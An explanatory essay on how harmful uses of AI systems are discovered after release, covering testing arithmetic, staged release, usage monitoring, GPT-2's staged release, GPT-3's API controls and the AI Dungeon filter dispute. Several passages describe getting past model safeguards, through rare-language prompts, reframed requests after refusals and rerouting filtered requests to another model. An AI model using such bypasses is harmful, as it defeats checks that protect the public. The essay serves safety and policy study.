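# How users discover new ways to misuse AI systems after release, and what staged release can do about it

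## What misuse discovery is, and why testers miss what users find

Misuse discovery is the process by which people find harmful uses of an AI system that its developer did not foresee at release. These people include testers hired by the developer, outside researchers, members of the public who find a harmful use by accident while playing with the product, and criminals who look for one. Much of this happens after release, because that is when most people first get access to the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. No testing team is close to that size, and testers also differ from the public in ways that a bigger team would not fix.

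Solaiman wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that systems which generate text, images or sound are so new that their uses and misuses are "still being discovered". Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world.

### Misuse, and what makes a method new

People misuse an AI system when they use it to cause harm or to break the law or the provider's rules. This includes committing fraud, making sexual images of someone without their consent, and breaking a rule without hurting anyone. It excludes accidents and harm that a model causes without anyone intending it.

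The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a narrower notion of misuse. Its draft voluntary guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), deal with deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security, such as weapons development and cyberattacks. They define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its size. Under that definition, a misuse method that turns up once in ten million uses can still matter a great deal if the resulting harm is severe enough.

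A misuse method is novel if the developer had not tested for it or did not expect it at release. Sometimes the goal is new. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Democratising AI* that someone could use an AI tool for finding medicines to search for toxins. Sometimes the goal is familiar but the technique is new, as when a model refuses a request in English but complies with it in a language that was rare in its training data. Sometimes only the combination of tools is new, as when a scammer has a chatbot write a script, a voice generator read it aloud and an ordinary dialling program place the calls.

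These differences matter because each sort of novelty gets past a different defence. A new goal gets past testing, because nobody writes a test for a goal that nobody has thought of. A new technique defeats existing safeguards, which are measures that prevent, block or detect misuse. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. A new combination of tools may not require a jailbreak, since every tool in it can be doing what its maker intended.

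A surprising output may not be enough to cause a new harm. NIST notes that harm to the public usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier. The rest may need equipment, a means of distribution or physical work, and the person may already have tools that work better than the model. The relevant measure is therefore the capability gain (also called uplift), which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available.

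### The arithmetic of rare discoveries

Suppose that each use of a system has a small chance p of revealing some misuse method. The chance that a single use does not reveal it is 1 − p. If the uses are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at one in a million, the numbers run as follows.

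| Uses (n) | Chance that at least one reveals the method | Expected number of revealing uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

A developer who runs 1,000 tests will therefore almost certainly miss this method, but users will almost certainly find it within 10 million uses. If 700 million people each made one request in a week, the method would turn up about 700 times.

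Success in testing can mislead too. If a system has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of showing up in any given use, 1,000 tests will find one of them on average. The developer fixes it, reasonably thinks the testing worked, and releases a system with about 999 weaknesses left. Ten million uses would expose nearly all of them.

Solving the formula for p shows how high the failure rate could still be after n tests find nothing. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that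 limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The rule is widely used in medicine, where a trial of a few thousand patients has to stand in for everyone who will later take the drug. It gives an upper limit, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety practice, warns that for side effects no trial patient had, frequencies calculated with the rule can be higher than the true ones. The opposite mistake, assuming a drug is safe because no harm was reported, is worse. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, says that any claim of "no serious adverse effects" should prompt questions about how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Both warnings apply directly to AI testing.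 If the tester doesn't recognise a harmful output, the test counts as clean and the upper limit is wrong.

Even very large tests have the same limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed to avoid relying on small, hand-written test sets. The researchers took the openings of users' real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the instances of bad behaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases. Yet they acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The formula gives it a little under a 10% chance of appearing.

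### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that p is the same for every use, but in practice it depends heavily on who is using the system and what they want from it.

Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to do some particular harm, and each of their attempts has a one-in-100 chance of working. If everyone uses the system equally often, the average p, the chance that a given use causes that harm, is one in a million. A tester with the same harm in mind and the same ability will succeed within 300 tries about 95% of the time, while one who has never thought of the harm may not find it in three million. This is the best argument for targeted testing, since a few hundred attempts are plenty if they aim at the right harm, but it also explains why targeted testing misses harms that testers haven't thought of. Individual requests also carry very unequal risk, so a model can look safe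 in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns.

Skill and resources are also hard to imitate. A developer may lack the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a determined attacker has, and NIST adds that realistic imitation can be too dangerous or unethical. For example, testers cannot make intimate images of a real person without consent in order to check whether the system allows it. The draft suggests compensating by giving testers advantages, such as extra access to the model or a hard task split into pieces. This seems sensible when testers lack time or skill, but it helps less when they lack ideas.

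Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes bypass safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in the model's training data. A team that tests mostly in English could miss this however many tests it runs, while a user who speaks such a language might discover it on the first day.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, but persistent users learn from refusals. NIST observes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary reframes the request or adds text to it. The hundredth attempt by one persistent user may therefore be much more likely to work than the first attempts of a hundred casual users.

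Users also copy each other. The formula gives the chance that somebody finds a method, and a method that spreads only has to be found once. After the finder posts it, the number of people who use it depends on how quickly the post spreads and how quickly the developer responds, and very little on p. A method with odds of one in a million can be in common use within days, even if the model hasn't changed.

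Finally, the system itself changes after release. Developers connect models to browsers, files and other companies' software, and each connection allows uses that nobody could have tried before. Williams and colleagues list new third-party tools and connectors, new applications and world events among the things that can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. Some of their results support this. When they replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They also found that, for the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between models, though OpenAI's own adjustments after release may explain part of that. Their study measures misbehaviour by models, not misuse by people. Misuse probably changes more, if anything, because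 the people behind it are actively looking for new methods.

### Three ways to find a method early

Developers have three main means of finding misuse methods before those methods do much damage.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. It usually takes place before release, in controlled conditions. It tests whether particular people, with particular goals and limited time, can get the system to do something bad. It can reveal a serious weakness before anyone has suffered from it, but it provides almost no information about how many members of the public will want to exploit that weakness or what they would do with the result.

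Staged release means giving access in steps and using each step to look for problems before taking the next. It puts the system in front of people with their own purposes, while their number is still small enough for the developer to change course. The steps can take several forms:

- by model size, with the smaller and weaker versions coming out first;
- by group of users, starting with a few whom the developer has identified and approved (known as vetted access) and widening from there;
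- by function, so that riskier abilities arrive later than the rest, or never reach the general public;
- by mode of access, so that people can use the model on the developer's computers before anyone can download it.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two practices that often go by the same name. In a gradual release of access, the developer starts with selected customers, then adds more, and can update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong. In a staged release of weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the developer first provides monitored access and publishes the weights last. Unlike the earlier steps, publishing the weights cannot be undone.

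Seger and colleagues make the case for widening access because wide use shows developers how people use and misuse a product in more contexts than they "would have been able to test, let alone imagine, internally". They add that the pauses between stages give society time to adapt and to strengthen vulnerable systems. However, a stage small enough to be safe may have too few users, or users too well behaved, to reveal the misuses that the public will find.

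NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk the model may actually pose in use, because people keep learning how to misuse a model and get around its safeguards after release. The margin should be larger where the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

Usage monitoring is automated and human review of how people use a deployed system, done to find misuse. It is the only one of the three that covers the full volume of real use. NIST recommends a lightweight automated scan of everything, followed by human review of what the scan flags. The scan often relies on a classifier, a smaller AI system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or harmful. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend that providers also watch publications and online forums, where people often describe unexpected uses.

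Users can find a method of misuse without the provider ever learning of it. Suppose that a provider notices one in every 100 uses of some method. If p is one in a million, 10 million uses of the system will contain about ten instances, and the chance that the provider notices even one is just under 10%. Users will almost certainly have found the method, probably without the provider knowing. New goals are especially easy to miss, because a classifier's designers need some idea of what it should label. When a user combines several tools, a provider also sees only the part that involves its own. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated with human review among its open questions.

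### From closed systems to open weights

How much of this a developer can do depends on how it releases the model. Solaiman arranged the release options on a six-level gradient, drawing on systems developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the provider can watch or undo | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | There is no outside use to watch | Google's Imagen |
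| Gradual or staged | Access that grows over time | Varies by stage; the provider can pause between stages | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the provider's servers | Use of the model; the provider can revoke access | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection through which other software can send requests | Users and their activity; the provider can limit request rates | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
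| Downloadable | The model itself, without components such as the training data | Very little; users can disable content filters | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with documentation | Very little; controls are hard to enforce | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Although staged release is in this list, it is a way of moving along the gradient more than a point on it. For misuse discovery, the important division is between the API and the download. The options above that division are hosted models in the broad sense, which run on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor, change or withdraw them. Below it are open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run without the developer's oversight.

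At several of these levels, a developer can also choose whether access is public or gated (restricted to approved people). Gating works fairly well for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off an account, but badly for a download, because one approved person can pass the file to everybody else. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Those weights leaked to the public about a week later, which Seger and colleagues considered predictable.

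Outside researchers can study an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can only send questions to, and they may find weaknesses that the developer's staff missed. Solaiman also worries that closed release concentrates power in a few large companies, which then decide alone what counts as acceptable use. But open weights also let more people find ways to misuse the model, while the developer sees only what becomes public. When a harmful method does come to light, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation. NIST therefore suggests offering a model through an API to understand its effects before making the weights available.

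Over the five years that Solaiman studied, developers of language models moved towards closed and limited access, especially for the most powerful models from large companies. The shift dates from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

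## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in four sizes

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it can continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced the model and listed four malicious uses the company foresaw: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and published a version less than a tenth of that size.

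OpenAI had no release schedule at first and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), a follow-up dated 20 August, accompanied the third version. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the release of the fourth and last version on 5 November.

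| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model-sharing agreement that other labs could copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

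(OpenAI's early posts gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### Why size stood in for risk

OpenAI could not measure the risk of misuse directly, but it knew each model's exact size, and larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the release, explains that OpenAI staggered it so that experience with the smaller models would inform decisions about the larger ones.

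Reliability matters to a spammer because someone has to discard the bad drafts. Even the full model took a few tries to produce a good sample, and on familiar topics about half its outputs were reasonable. A smaller model produces more bad drafts, which take more of the user's time to sort through. In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more misuse risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest.

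Model size is still a rough measure of the risk of misuse. Once a small model can write text good enough for a particular misuse, withholding a larger one does little to prevent it.

### The work between the stages

From May, OpenAI shared the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security. By August it had partnered with four research organisations to analyse them. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied its use for propaganda. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect the model's text after the model was trained further.

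At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% reflects what a human editor can do with GPT-2 and is weak evidence about its unselected output.

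A later Cornell survey asked people to score text from three sizes of the model for credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said that the small second increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Judging by these scores, most of the persuasive power seems to have been public already by August. Solaiman and colleagues also report that one article from the 774-million version scored higher than both the real article and the full model's articles, which is another reason not to give size too much weight.

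The Middlebury researchers tested a more specific misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on specialised text) to write in the manner of four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremist groups could use the model this way, but not that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Extremists can already write their own propaganda, so the model would probably help them by letting them produce more of it.

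OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from human-written web pages, and it was right about 95% of the time. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The reason is that most text is genuine. Suppose 1% of a million posts are synthetic and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it correctly flags 9,500 synthetic posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human-written. At 99.9%, it flags 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from.

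### What OpenAI found, and what it could have missed

OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions it had released. Solaiman and colleagues describe monitoring public forums, where they found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Participants showed little technical understanding, and the researchers thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. They warned that more capable groups, such as those backed by states, are harder to observe.

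In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, written instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

This statement is careful, but it is weaker evidence that misuse was rare than it may seem. Suppose k people misuse a model and the developer has a chance d of noticing each one. If the cases are independent, the chance of noticing none of them is (1 − d)^k. If d is 50%, the developer would miss all of five cases only about 3% of the time, so finding nothing would be good evidence that misuse was rare. If d is 1%, the developer would miss all of 50 cases about 61% of the time. Nobody knows what d was for GPT-2, but it must have been close to zero for a criminal who downloaded the weights, ran them privately and never discussed it in public.

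An experiment from the same weeks shows how much could go unnoticed. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, the researcher Max Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that a program submitted 1,001 of these comments to a US government website, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 received. Weiss then asked 108 people, who had all passed a test on easier examples, to distinguish a sample of the comments from those written by others. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

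Weiss had marked the comments so that officials could identify them, and withdrew them afterwards. This was research, so it does not contradict OpenAI's statement. But Weiss submitted the last comment six days before OpenAI published the full model, and did not publish the study until December. Someone who had done the same thing to misuse the model would have had no reason to publish anything.

Automated campaigns had already pursued the same goal in 2017, when they sent millions of comments about internet regulation to another US agency. They produced most of these by swapping synonyms in stock sentences, and analysts could later identify those comments by their repeated structure. Weiss's technique was new because GPT-2 made every comment different. Weiss needed only the smallest version of the model, and made up for its weakness by reading 2,082 generated comments and keeping just under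 half. Weiss told a W3C mailing list that the whole attack took about a week to develop.

### Objections to the delay

Researchers began to object within days. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics who work on language as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract press coverage. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported accusations of a "media stunt" and noted that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

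OpenAI answered that it was experimenting. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Etzioni's doubt was reasonable, since OpenAI itself suspected that the publicity had got people talking about misuse. Clark has since grown warier of using imagined future risks to justify present policy, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), though Clark still stood by OpenAI's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

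Other critics said that the delay obstructed research. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that the delay put academics "at a big disadvantage" (interview reproduced in The Lowdown Blog, 2019). Universities could rarely afford to train such a model themselves.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that outsiders cannot verify a result without the model, and that secrecy is the wrong defence against technologies that work by deceiving people. Photoshop, Zhang argued, did little damage to society because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. On this view, a developer should make the power of text generators widely known and, if it delays release at all, do so briefly and set a fixed date.

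I would put the crux here: does awareness protect people from fake text? Weiss's results suggest that it may not be enough.

The 108 people in that survey had practised on examples and knew that a program had written some of the comments, but they still could not tell which ones. Awareness of such programs might make readers doubt everything they read online, but that would hurt honest commenters too.

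OpenAI responded to the complaint about research with its sharing programme and published sample outputs. According to Lawfare in October 2019, sharing with trusted participants had reduced the tendency of closed publication to favour large institutions over small ones. The programme most helped the partners, whom OpenAI chose.

### Replication as a limit on delay

Delaying a release only works while nobody else releases an equivalent model. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people in the field time to talk. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

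Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 using free computing time from a Google programme. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* set out Leahy's plan to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to. After discussions with OpenAI and others, Leahy kept it private. The model matched the original in size and hardware but turned out to be much weaker. On one standard test of word prediction, where lower is better, *Addendum* reports a score of 43.79 for Leahy's model and 18.67 for GPT-2.

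In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its scores were similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and said that neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for detecting generated text.

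A delay is therefore useful only until the developer releases the model or somebody else publishes a comparable one, whichever comes first. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but the public had a close substitute after about six. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it was completing the plan partly to give the field a test case of a full staged release. It also said that publishing the weights would help people detect GPT-2's text, a reason similar to one the Brown students had given.

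Delaying a release can still be useful when others are able to replicate the model. Several other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and the company Hugging Face, held back their own larger models in 2019, and six months is long enough to run a survey or build a detector. But the time before others can replicate a model gets shorter as computing gets cheaper. Willison reported that by May 2024 a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

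### Whether the stages could have revealed a new misuse

In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the full model. Such use could affect the plan only if OpenAI heard about it, and OpenAI had no record of what people asked the models for because all four versions were open-weight. A website called Talk to Transformer let people try the released models without downloading them, but an outside developer, Adam King, had launched it.

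OpenAI learned mostly about uses that people chose to make public. For example, a company built a tool on GPT-2 that completes lines of computer code, a harmless use missing from OpenAI's February list of likely applications. OpenAI found out because companies advertise their products. People who run phishing campaigns don't advertise them, so the staged release was much better suited to revealing unexpected benefits than unexpected misuse.

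The partners could find misuse without monitoring, because they ran the experiments themselves. But they mostly investigated dangers that OpenAI had already named, such as disinformation, or that their own specialism suggested, such as extremist propaganda, and four teams could not try everything that people who downloaded the model might try.

The gaps between releases were also short, roughly three months each. The smallest model had been public for more than eight months before Weiss used it to flood a comment site, and by the time the study appeared, OpenAI had released all four sizes. Even an earlier warning would only have let OpenAI stop the next release.

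OpenAI kept its next language model, GPT-3, on its own computers. In 2025 it announced plans for another open language model, which its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

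## GPT-3 from 2020 to 2022: the misuse OpenAI did not expect

GPT-3 was OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 and the first language model it sold as a service. From June 2020, customers could send text to the model through an API and receive a continuation. OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not do with GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave this control as one reason for not publishing GPT-3's weights, along with its need for revenue and the cost of running such a large model.

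### How OpenAI controlled access

OpenAI first released GPT-3 in a private beta, admitting only some of the developers who applied. They could experiment with it, but needed further approval before offering an application to the public. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, especially easy to misuse.

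OpenAI also limited how many tokens a customer could use in total (a quota) and how fast they could send requests (a rate limit). A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word on average. These caps are crude, but they slow any misuse that depends on volume, including kinds nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and the service was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI still reviewed every application, but it could not read all the text they produced. Reading one day's output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours. OpenAI instead watched for signs of misuse, red-teamed some of its customers' applications and offered a filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive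 or unsafe. It set the filter to be cautious, which produced more false alarms.

Over the next two years OpenAI relaxed its checks on who could start using the model and relied more on monitoring how people used it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records the later steps.

| Date | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Apply to join the private beta, then get approval for each application before launch |
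| November 2021 | Sign up without a waiting list (in supported countries), then get approval before launch |
| October 2022 | Submit the application for review, but launch without waiting for the answer |
| November 2022 | Follow the rules, with no need to register the application |

OpenAI (2021) said its safeguards had made it possible to end the waiting list, and later said it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Detection thus replaced model size, which OpenAI had used for GPT-2, as the condition for moving to the next stage. OpenAI did not say how much misuse its systems had to catch before it would move on.

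### What OpenAI feared and what it found

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that misuse is hard to anticipate because people use models for purposes that researchers never intended. It still listed several possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays, and pretexting (inventing a story to win someone's trust).

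Of these risks, OpenAI paid particular attention to influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code. It then detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

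OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be. Spam clearly belongs in the second group, since both the paper and the launch announcement had mentioned it. Racist role-play seems to belong in the first, because nearly everything on the 2020 list involves using text to deceive somebody else, whereas a person acting out a fantasy wants the text for their own use.

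These two mistakes need different remedies. More imaginative red-teaming might have turned up the role-play, but it would not have revealed how much medical spam to expect. OpenAI based its forecasts on its own research and that of outside experts, who probably knew more about propaganda than about what spammers find profitable.

OpenAI found that academic datasets for evaluating language models often didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some tested only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those real users write. OpenAI therefore built its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers for categories such as hate speech and erotic content. It also used the classifiers to remove material from later models' training data.

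### The limit on output length

OpenAI designed its early cap on the length of GPT-3's output around the wrong threat. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to write such texts would save propagandists a lot of work, so it limited how much text an application could generate at once. In the OpenAI forum thread *Content Completer requirements library*, developers quoted the rule that a tool could not let users generate more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of their choosing.

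The 30-token cap allowed about 22 words per request. A 600-word article takes about 800 tokens, so a propagandist who obeyed the cap would need at least 27 requests and would have to make the pieces fit together. A 20-word comment on somebody else's article would need only one request. The cap therefore made long articles much more laborious to produce but did not slow down short comments. A quota limits the two more evenly, because a customer with 240,000 tokens would run out after 300 such articles or 8,000 comments of 30 tokens each.

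A cap like this applies to everyone, but it is hard to tell whether it works. If no long propaganda appears, the cap may have prevented it, or propagandists may never have wanted to write any. OpenAI got some evidence from a pilot study of longer texts with a small number of customers. It found that restricting length had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short content could be the greater risk, because it can amplify misleading material or increase engagement with it. For example, a propagandist could write one false story by hand and use a model to produce hundreds of approving comments.

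The pilot is weak evidence for this, however. OpenAI published no violation rates and did not say how many customers took part. Customers who have agreed to work closely with the provider are also less likely to misuse the model than strangers are. The result suggests that the cap achieved little among customers like these, but it is weaker evidence of what propagandists would do with open access to long outputs. The claim about short content is also tentative, and OpenAI reported no measurement of the harm from short or long content. OpenAI had already addressed short content in February 2021, when it clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

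Meanwhile, the cap was a nuisance to honest developers. One complained on the forum that an approved company's tool could write a whole paragraph at a time, and another got 147 tokens from a different product. An OpenAI employee replied that some applications had older approvals or belonged to selected partners. Other developers thought this unfairly favored whoever had arrived first. In January 2022, OpenAI simplified its rules on writing articles and advertising copy.

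### AI Dungeon: misuse inside a customer's product

The best-documented misuse of GPT-3 happened in AI Dungeon, a game by the Utah startup Latitude. A player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Although the game was very open-ended, OpenAI promoted it in its marketing and did not make Latitude use the content filters it required of most customers, as Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported.

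OpenAI said that in April 2021, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were using the game to generate stories depicting sexual encounters involving children. The game had adopted GPT-3 about nine months earlier. In the game's first months, some players had posted warnings online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and Latitude had already banned people it caught generating such stories. OpenAI might have learned of the problem sooner by reading the game's public forums.

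Latitude gives a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing these stories and began the discussions with OpenAI, which then changed its policy to prohibit the stories. In an essay that appeared as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, recalls discovering the crisis that spring. The two companies may have noticed the problem independently. Either way, someone found it by looking at what players had produced, long after release.

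Adler recalls that users started some of the sexual scenes and the AI started others. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune its model, and Latitude says that OpenAI's original model had also been exposed to such material. OpenAI has acknowledged that it first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered its training data less aggressively than it might have. When the model introduced sexual content unprompted, banning the player punished them for a fault in the system.

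#### The filter

Latitude switched on a new filter on 26 April 2021 without telling its players. It says it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence and adult sexual content that the game allowed. Players soon found that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" could set off the filter. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and blocked scenes in which a mother hugged her children goodbye. Other players posted examples that the filter should have caught but hadn't. Latitude later admitted that its automated system had wrongly banned some people.

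#### Private stories and the people who read them

Many players were more upset about human review. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag seemed correct, they might look through the player's other stories. Some of this writing was very personal. One player told Vice that they used the game to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child, and compared the new policy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom.

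A player exploited a security flaw to download stories, analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. This figure includes stories about consenting adults and doesn't show how many involved children, but it gives some idea of how much private material an imprecise filter could send to reviewers.

Some of that material leaked in May 2021, when about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission.

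#### Where the players went

The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. NovelAI, a new rival built on an open-weight model that OpenAI had no way to monitor, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord chat server within days. Many of them probably objected to the surveillance and the false alarms rather than to the ban itself, but anyone who wanted the banned content could also switch to NovelAI.

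In August 2021 Latitude ended manual review of players' stories and announced a compromise, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players got fewer interruptions but slower responses. This solved OpenAI's problem, since its own model no longer answered these requests. The game could still answer them under Latitude's narrower rules, so how well anyone else was protected depended on Latitude.

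In November 2021 OpenAI banned all adult content from its API, saying that its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. Adler's essay also attributes the ban to some users' intense attachment to chatbots, which OpenAI lacked the tools to manage safely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned the plan in March 2026 amid concerns from investors and its own staff.

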